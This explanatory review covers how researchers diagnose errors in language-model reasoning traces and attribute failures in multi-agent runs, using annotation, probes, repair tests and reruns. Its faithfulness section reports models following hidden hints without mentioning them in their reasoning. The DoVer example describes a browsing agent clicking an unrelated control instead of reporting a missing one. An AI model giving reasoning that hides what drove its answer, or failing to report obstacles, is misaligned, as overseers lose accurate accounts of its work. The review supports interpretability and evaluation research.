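These figures are rough. The annotator judged each error's contribution by reading the trace, without rerunning anything. A second person labelled about half of the traces for the presence of a scoping error, and the two agreed only weakly (kappa 0.312) before they settled their disagreements.

Smink also had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B make these judgements on the full test sets, where it could see the correct answers. It judged that the scoping errors it found had contributed to a wrong answer in 93.2% of fact-checking cases and 97.8% of financial ones. It reported scoping errors in only 4.8% of the fact-checks with the right verdict, while the annotator found them in 42.1%. Smink concludes that the model searched harder for errors when the final answer was wrong. If other diagnosing models do the same, they will miss most of the harmless errors and treat almost every error they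 find as a cause.

### Does the text reflect what produced the answer?

Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a reason for its answer that they control, such as a hint in the prompt that "an expert thinks the answer is B". They then check whether the model changes its answer to B and whether its trace mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often follow hints without mentioning them, so their reasoning can be a justification for an answer they reached some other way. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on reasoning models in 2025 and, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), found that these models also rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

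Suppose the dosage question had included the line "a colleague got 385 mg". The subject model might have taken 385 from that line and then written a bad unit conversion that produced it. A diagnosing model would label this a unit conversion error, and the trace would support that label, even though the real cause was the hint.

A newer result suggests that the trace may add surprisingly little information about such influences. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also describes this work. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model that read the whole trace. Probes applied after the reasoning predicted it better than the language model did.

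Reasoning models also tend to settle on an answer before they stop writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how likely each answer was after every step. They found that the model typically shifts sharply from passing guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no effect on performance. Even an obvious error in the later steps can't have caused a wrong answer that the model had already settled on.

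Still, the written reasoning often affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each step, had the model finish each one 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They treated a step as mattering if it changed that share. When small Qwen3 models answered maths problems wrongly without their "thinking" mode, only 1% to 3% of the responses were already likely at the start to end in the wrong answer the model gave. With thinking mode on, the figure for the smallest model was 12.4%. So in most cases, some of what the models wrote did affect the answer. Nearly all responses to the hardest competition problems had at least one step that mattered, while fewer responses to easier problems did.

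A reader wouldn't always pick the steps that mattered. In one geometry trace, two steps looked almost identical because in both the model raised the possibility that it had made an error. The first had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

In wrong answers, the type of step that most often mattered was the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the smallest model, with thinking mode off, often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. If a diagnosing model attributes such an answer to an earlier slip, it has identified a real error that didn't cause the wrong answer. With thinking mode on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong responses and suddenly in 24%. When many steps each make a wrong answer slightly more likely,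 there may be no single cause.

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could identify the important steps by reading the trace. Capable models beat a baseline based on how common such steps are, but scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allows. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on wrong answers, but not on right ones. The text of a wrong answer therefore seems to contain much of the information needed to identify these steps, but prompting a general model doesn't extract it reliably.

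It is also hard to give a model a single score for faithfulness. Some tests edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined whether training a model to do better on one kind of test also helps on the other. It found that the two are related but asymmetric.

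### When only a summary is available

Some companies don't show users their models' full reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, for example, users saw a summary instead of the raw text. A diagnosing model that receives a summary is reading one model's description of another model's reasoning.

For the dosage trace, a summary might read "converted the weight to kilograms and multiplied by the daily amount". This is accurate, but it leaves out 77 kg, the only direct evidence of the bad conversion. A summary may also omit a correction that the subject model made, or hide a contradiction. The diagnosing model would then have to guess the error from the final answer.

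Summaries of reasoning traces can be useful because they remove dead ends that a diagnosing model might mistake for errors. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compress long traces to the steps that influenced the final answer, then looked for errors in the remaining steps. But deciding which steps influenced the answer requires a judgement about causes, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that models often get this judgement wrong.

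### Tracing failures inside the model

Another option is to look at the model's internal computation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models in instruction-following, maths, coding and agent tasks.

The researchers first looked for the earliest token where the output went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two models agreed on. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would correct the output. They then worked backwards through the network to estimate how much each input word had contributed to the model choosing the wrong token over the right one.

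In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style with no commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The analysis showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely, though it should have. In a larger version of the model, it clearly did. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

The method needs a wrong token and a replacement that rescues the answer, and most failures had no such pair. The usable share of failures was 17.0% for agent tasks, 19.6% for code, 20.8% for instructions and 40.7% for maths, or about 196 failures in total. On every benchmark except maths, the weights on the input words were enough to explain most of the usable cases. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even after a closer look at the network's layers. In one, the model had to give the digit that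 follows "1.4" in the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20. It chose 0 instead of 1, and the analysis couldn't show why.

Outside maths, the method could have explained at most about 19% of the failures, because the rest were not usable cases. A failure counted as explained when the researchers recognised a pattern in the weights on the input tokens, which leaves room for interpretation. Some firmer support comes from the finding that hiding about two of the most heavily weighted input tokens was enough, on average, to change the wrong token. But all the failures came from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

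### The repair test

A repair test doesn't require access to the model's internals. After correcting the suspected step, researchers delete everything that follows it and have the subject model continue many times, because the same model can continue the same text differently. For comparison, they also run continuations with the wrong step left in place:

repair effect = chance of a right answer after correcting the step − chance of a right answer with the step left alone

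Suppose the subject model reaches the right answer in 15 of 20 continuations with the correction and in 2 of 20 without it. The repair effect is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. With so few continuations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the correction helped, but not enough to distinguish this step from another with an effect of 0.5.

The measure that Du and colleagues use, called advantage, is closely related. It compares continuing after a step with continuing from just before it, where the model is free to write something different:

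advantage = chance of a right answer after the step − chance of a right answer from just before it

(For most of their analyses, they replace "a right answer" with "the model's original answer".)

Using both comparisons shows where the repair effect comes from. Suppose the subject model gets 11 of 20 right when it restarts just before the wrong step. The wrong step then has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45. Letting the model try the step again recovers 0.45 of the 0.65 repair effect, and the correction adds only 0.20. This looks like a slip that the model often avoids, so a second attempt would be a reasonable fix. If restarting had succeeded in only 2 of 20 cases, the model would probably be unable to do the step without help, and a second attempt would be useless.

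### Testing two errors at once

The dosage trace, with its bad conversion and its missed condition, shows what can go wrong when researchers repair one error at a time:

| Correction | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 × 5 | 385 mg |
| Conversion only | 70 × 5 | 350 mg |
| Missed condition only | 77 × 5 ÷ 2 | 192.5 mg |
| Both | 70 × 5 ÷ 2 | 175 mg |

If a trace contains two mistakes and the subject model always repeats the one that wasn't corrected, correcting either alone has no effect, but correcting both raises the chance of a right answer from 0 to 1. A researcher who tested the two steps separately would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Zhang and colleagues define a "decisive" error as one whose correction turns failure into success, so by their definition this trace has no decisive error.

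The number of possible combinations of corrections doubles with each suspected error, so testing every combination for ten errors would take 1,024 tests. To train a weaker model, *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) instead corrects the model's errors one at a time, in order. A diagnosing model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finds an error and corrects it, and the weaker model continues from there. If the new answer is still wrong, the diagnosing model looks for the next error only in the new text. This repeats until the answer is right or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

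On the dosage trace, the first round would replace 77 kg with 70 kg, and the weaker model would answer 350 mg. The second round would correct the missed condition, and the model would answer 175 mg. This would show that the two corrections together were enough, but not that both were necessary. To check that, researchers would have to undo each correction while keeping the other. Undoing either one makes the answer wrong again, so both errors contributed.

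### Other reasons a repair might work

A correction can give away the answer. If the diagnosing model replaces the conversion with "154 lb is 70 kg, so each dose is 175 mg", a right answer doesn't show that the conversion caused the error. Even "70 kg, with two doses a day" would fix the missed condition as well as the conversion. The risk is greater near the end of a trace, because correcting the last line always produces the right answer. The correction should change as little as possible, and a program can at least check that it doesn't contain the reference answer.

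The weaker model may also recover without any help. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) stopped models partway through problems, at points where their current answer was wrong, and let them continue without correction. Qwen3 reached the right answer in 26.6% of these continuations and a DeepSeek model in 18.9%. A single success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair caused it.

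The chance of recovery varies too much between traces for a researcher to simply subtract an average rate. If Qwen3 had a 26.6% chance of recovering at every such point, at least one of four continuations would succeed 71% of the time. The actual figure was 35.7%. So at most points none of the four continuations recovered, and at the others about three in four did. The repair test therefore includes continuations with the wrong step left unchanged, to measure the chance of recovery for each trace.

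Another useful control is to rewrite steps that nobody suspects, which shows how often a rewrite succeeds regardless of the diagnosis. *EDIT* chose steps that seemed to have caused a wrong exam mark, rewrote them, and let the grading model continue four times. A rewrite succeeded if at least one continuation reached the correct mark. On biology answers, this happened for 33.5% of the chosen steps and 30.0% of random steps from similar positions in the trace. On history answers, the figures were 22.0% and 16.6%. Most of the successes therefore didn't depend on finding the right step.

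A third control replaces the error with a different error. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 answers that began with a wrong fact and went on to make further claims. When they corrected that first fact and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting another wrong fact lowered the share about as much, so the improvement can't be attributed to the correction being true. With only 111 answers, the test could have missed a modest difference between the two.

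Sadi and colleagues also asked the models for each of the 111 missing facts on its own, and the models could supply only 2. On these obscure questions, the first error came from missing knowledge. This counts against the popular explanation that a model knows the truth but sticks to its first false statement for consistency.

Repair tests can also miss real causes. Long traces often repeat the same information, so correcting one step may not change the answer if the model takes the value from another step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one step at a time, with the rest of the trace left intact, had no meaningful effect on the answer in the vast majority of cases, and attributes this to redundancy. The repair test deletes everything after the corrected step, which removes later copies of the error but not earlier ones.

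All of these tests require researchers to edit the subject model's trace and have the model continue from it, which they can't do if they have only a summary. Some agent tasks are also hard to rerun. For those, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model predict whether the repair would have worked, which replaces the test with another judgement.

### Does acting on the diagnoses help?

Researchers can also test a diagnosis indirectly by designing a fix based on it and measuring whether the subject model improves. This gives weaker evidence than a repair test because a fix can help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. The best comparison is with a similar fix that isn't based on the diagnosis.

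Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, made such a comparison. They read the wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave to 583 maths problems and sorted the errors by hand into 21 types. They then wrote a prompt with five checks aimed at eight of the common types, such as whether the model had extracted every condition from the question. One control prompt only told the model to pay particular attention, and another had two broad checks on logic and understanding. The table shows the average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems:

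| Model | Standard prompt | "Pay attention" | Two broad checks | Five specific checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,110.9 | 1,104.8 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 | 596.2 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.7 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

The specific checks worked best with every model. In one problem, a collection of at least 200 eggs leaves one over when packed in twelves or in thirteens, and the model has to find the smallest possible number of eggs. The model ignored the 200-egg minimum and answered 157 with the standard prompt, but found the right answer, 313, with the specific checks.

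But the gains are weak evidence for the detailed diagnosis. Qwen3 made 36% fewer errors, but the two broad checks achieved almost nine-tenths of that improvement. Llama and Gemma made only 2.9% and 1.8% fewer errors. The 4,300 test problems also came from the same collection as the 583 the researchers had studied, and probably included most of them. Yoshida and colleagues didn't label the remaining errors, so it's unknown whether the prompt reduced the types it targeted. If it reduced arithmetic slips as much as those types, the improvement would be no evidence for the diagnosis.

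*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding control. GPT-4o-mini labelled and criticised wrong answers by small models. The method, CritICL, then gives a larger model from the same family as the small ones five of these answers with their critiques, chosen to match the family's most common kinds of failure. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with people's almost as well as people agreed with each other (kappa 0.74 against 0.80).

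With CritICL, Qwen2.5-72B solved 84.0% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 80.5% with five ordinary worked examples. Shuffling the failure labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the intended kinds of failure, lowered CritICL's score to 81.6%, removing about two-thirds of the gain. This is fairly good evidence that the labels contain useful information, though a label could help select relevant examples without naming the true cause of any failure.

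The averages across four benchmarks show the same pattern, at 59.9% for CritICL, 57.8% with shuffled labels and 56.8% for ordinary examples. These averages should be treated with some caution, because one of the scores on the 2025 edition of AIME doesn't fit the described method. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year, and the researchers describe a single answer per problem, so every score should be a multiple of 3.3%, but they report 24.6% for CritICL. CritICL also beat the strongest alternatives by an average of only 0.3 points across five benchmarks. Its main benefit is that it needs only one answer per problem, while a majority vote needs several.

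Diagnosed errors can also guide training. Weir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 200 wrong solutions and turn the errors into a checklist. A cheaper model, Amazon Nova Lite, then used the checklist to judge a small Qwen3 model's solutions during that model's training on competition maths. The small model solved 5.5% of the test problems before training and 15.2% after. It reached 10.5% when trained with Nova Lite judging without a checklist, and 16.1% when trained with a program that checked its answers against the correct ones.

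The test had about 340 problems, so the checklist's advantage over the plain judge is roughly 16 problems. The researchers report the best score from repeated tests during training, which probably makes every trained version look somewhat better than it is. They didn't try a checklist that Claude wrote without seeing any failures, so part of the gain may come from Claude's general knowledge of maths. Nova Lite rejected a solution if any checklist item applied, so it could give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and the small model would have learned just as much from it.

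## Does the method work on long records of AI agents?

An AI agent's record is a log of messages, tool calls and their results, and it is often far longer than a reasoning trace. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), one of the two sets of failed runs averages 119.7 steps per run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an agent may also continue for many steps before the effects of a bad decision show, unlike a traditional program, which raises an error at the point of failure.

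When several agents work together, they may share responsibility for a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an "orchestrator" agent plans the work and instructs agents that browse the web or handle files. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. A reader could reasonably blame either agent. The log may also leave out the instructions and web pages an agent was working from, which makes the agent's actions hard to judge.

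Researchers usually ask the diagnosing model to name one agent and one step as responsible for the failure. Agent accuracy is the share of records in which it names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. Agent accuracy is a much looser measure, because an agent may act dozens of times in one run. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of long records but the right step in only 6.9%.

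### Who&When and its first results

Zhang and colleagues introduced this task in 2025 with Who&When, their set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The agents worked on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests of general assistants that often require web research. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team for each question, and these records have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

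The three experts who labelled the runs first divided the records among themselves. For each record, they named the agent and step at fault, gave a reason, and noted any doubts. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's labels. They used the logs to judge which correction would have made a run succeed, and did not rerun the agents.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the records in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly halving the record to locate the mistake. It identified the agent at fault most often when it read everything at once (53.5% of the time), and the mistaken step most often when it read one step at a time (14.2%). These figures average the results for short and long records, with and without the reference answer. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at identifying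 the step fell to almost zero with all three methods.

It's unclear how far GPT-4o beat random guessing on the short records. It averaged 20.4% when it read one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 19.1%, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues put it at 12.1%, which better fits records of about nine steps.

GPT-4o did better when its results were totaled for each agent. With all three methods, it correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. That could help a developer decide which agent to work on first, but it is an easy test because there are only four agents to choose from.

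### Scores in October 2026

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results on Who&When:

| Model | Short records: agent | Short records: step | Long records: agent | Long records: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
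| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The table doesn't reliably show which model is best. Every score is a multiple of 1/63 or 1/28, so the test sets probably contained only 63 short and 28 long records. If so, GPT-5.6 Terra leads Claude Opus 5 by one record on the short set, and Claude Opus 4.8 leads by one record on the long set.

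The improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to sampling error, but the best models still identified the labelled step in only about half of the short records and just over a third of the long ones.

### Do models contain more information than they report?

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models hold information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. They had seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters read the records, and saved each model's internal activity at the end of every step. They then trained a probe on that activity to tell the labelled failing steps from the others. On new records, they chose the step with the highest probe score as the failing one.

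The probes identified failing steps more accurately than any of three ways of prompting the same model, for all seven models and on both short and long records. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found 47.6% of the failing steps in short records and 28.6% in long ones, compared with 14.3% and 7.1% for the best prompt.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from labelled examples and the prompted models didn't. A probe may also pick up superficial features of the steps that experts tend to blame. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that choosing the longest step was right in 19.5% of long records, more often than GPT-4o was with any of the three original methods.

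Probes may also work better on some types of failure than on others. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model with another set of agent records. The probe located 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap.

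A second experiment is better evidence that the small models can use some of this information. Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of each model that attended most to the failing step and increased those parts' influence on the answer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's step accuracy on short records to 30.2%, but they still needed labelled records to choose these parts.

These results don't show that large models contain more information than their answers show, because the researchers didn't probe any large models. The best probe scored below the best large models' ordinary answers on both kinds of record. Zheng and colleagues' statement that accuracy shows no clear trend with model size holds only among the small models. Under direct prompting, the small models scored between 8% and 22% on short records, and the large ones scored between 43% and 52%.

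### Is there one responsible step?

A low score may also come from doubtful labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long Who&When records and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven of the 14, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. These percentages are rough because there are so few records, but the labels do account for some of the apparent failures.

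Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, dropped the assumption that there is one right answer. They had three experts independently read 289 records and mark every step they thought had helped cause the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

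Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. If an agent starts writing code before anyone has searched the web, one expert may call that the mistake, while another may accept the plan and blame a later step. Others may reflect how strict each expert was, since experts could mark as many steps as they liked.

In and colleagues then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and had models rank them too. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with most credit for ranking highly the steps that all the experts had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short records and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at this task because of how earlier benchmarks were designed. The design of those benchmarks explains part of the difference, but the new measure is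 also more lenient, because a model earns some credit for a step that only one expert marked. A score of 0.44 still means that many important steps are missing or ranked too low.

Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agents' behaviour hadn't caused them to fail. A diagnosing model that must always name an agent would get all 12 wrong.

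### What fuller logs change

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes it impossible to identify the responsible step reliably in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. For example, if an agent searches for the wrong year, the mistake could be its own or could come from whoever wrote its instructions. A log that contains only the agents' outputs may not show which year the instructions gave.

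Chen and colleagues therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with the full input to every step, the tools' results and a description of the system. They gave a diagnosing model tools for searching each record, then removed parts of the information:

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
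| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The fuller logs nearly doubled step accuracy, and adding the agents' inputs helped most. Developers who control their own system can usually record these inputs, so this improvement is fairly easy to make.

The people labelling the records also agreed fairly well on which step was responsible, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.64 before any discussion. Fuller logs may have helped, but the labellers also had to choose one step, unlike the experts in the study by In and colleagues, and had a more specific rule for assigning blame.

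Under that rule, an early mistake isn't the responsible step if a later agent has the job of catching it. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a checking agent later approves it. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checking agent. Zhang and colleagues, who count the earliest decisive error, would normally choose the invented fact. A developer may want to fix both agents, but a diagnosing model can match only one of these labels.

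### Why later steps get the blame

On TraceElephant's Magentic-One records, the diagnosing model found 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. One possible reason is that an early planning mistake may not show until later. The other two systems in the benchmark did not show this pattern, so it may depend on how the agents organise their work.

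Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call the underlying problem "downstream contamination". In one Who&When record, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents' failed attempts to recover in the following steps look worse than the click itself.

Their method, SOAP, tries to pass the blame back. A small open model reads the record, and SOAP gives each step a score that is high when the model's internal activity lacks a pattern common in ordinary steps. SOAP then uses the model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one, and adjusts the scores:

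new score = own score + γ × weighted average of later steps' scores

Later steps get more weight if they draw heavily on the step in question, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a wrong search term at step 3 scores 5, and a failed retry at step 6, the last step, scores 7. Without the correction, step 6 gets the blame. If the weighted average of the scores after step 3 is 6 and γ is 0.5, step 3's score rises to 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Step 6 stays at 7 because nothing follows it, so step 3 now gets the blame.

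With Qwen3.5-9B, the correction raised step accuracy on the short Who&When records from 39.2% to 47.6%. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average gave only 40.2%, so the gain doesn't come merely from favouring earlier steps. On the long records, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 34.5%, or one more correct answer across three rounds of testing. With a DeepSeek model, the correction made no difference on the long records, because the procedure for choosing γ set it to zero. The results on long records are disappointing, since that is where an early mistake has the most time to cause visible trouble.

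SOAP's overall result on long records is still impressive for a small model, since the best of six prompting methods with GPT-5 reached only 25.3%. On short records, one of those methods beat SOAP with 49.2%. SOAP doesn't train on step labels, but the researchers used a fifth of the labelled records to choose its settings.

### Changing the step and rerunning the agents

All these scores measure agreement with human labels. A rerun can test the diagnosis itself, as the repair test does for reasoning traces. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o names a suspected mistake and rewrites the plan or an instruction to correct it. DoVer then restores the agents' saved state at that point and reruns them from there three times for each change.

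Ma and colleagues call a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They call it refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two runs but make little or no progress. Partly validated diagnoses led to clear progress without enough successes, and the rest are inconclusive:

| Tasks | Changes tested | Successful runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
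|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

One refuted diagnosis, which a reader might easily have believed, was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file. When told to open it again, the agent did so, and the run still failed.

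The success rates don't show how often the diagnoses were right. Ma and colleagues' main comparison lacks the control used in repair tests, where the run resumes from the same point with nothing changed. They compare DoVer with two methods in which a model criticises the final answer, and neither method rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. This suggests that stepping in earlier helps, but not that GPT-4o chose the right step. They also found that several changes could each rescue the same run, which is another reason to doubt that every failure has one responsible step.

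In some of the inconclusive cases, the browsing agent couldn't follow the new instruction because it had no way to jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers added these abilities, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive tasks.

Chen and colleagues also let their diagnosing model check its diagnoses by rerunning the agents. Step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven correct answers across 220 records.

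Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failures with a known cause. To create them, researchers planted one error in each successful run, reran the agents from that point, and kept only the runs that then failed. But planting an error can also leave clues to its location. Xu and Gao found that in two of the systems, a simple classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time could find 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, the steps after the planted error contained no reasoning text, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on those labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing text.

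A rerun also has to start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They saved 24 states, restored them and compared what followed with the original run. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed the problem.

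The saved states left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored run matched the original. The earlier mismatches never changed the final result in their test, but they didn't measure the effect on agents that use a language model. They also found no report of how closely restored runs match the originals for any of the rerun methods they reviewed, including DoVer. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by running the changed and unchanged versions from the same restored state, so that any fault in the restoration affects both.
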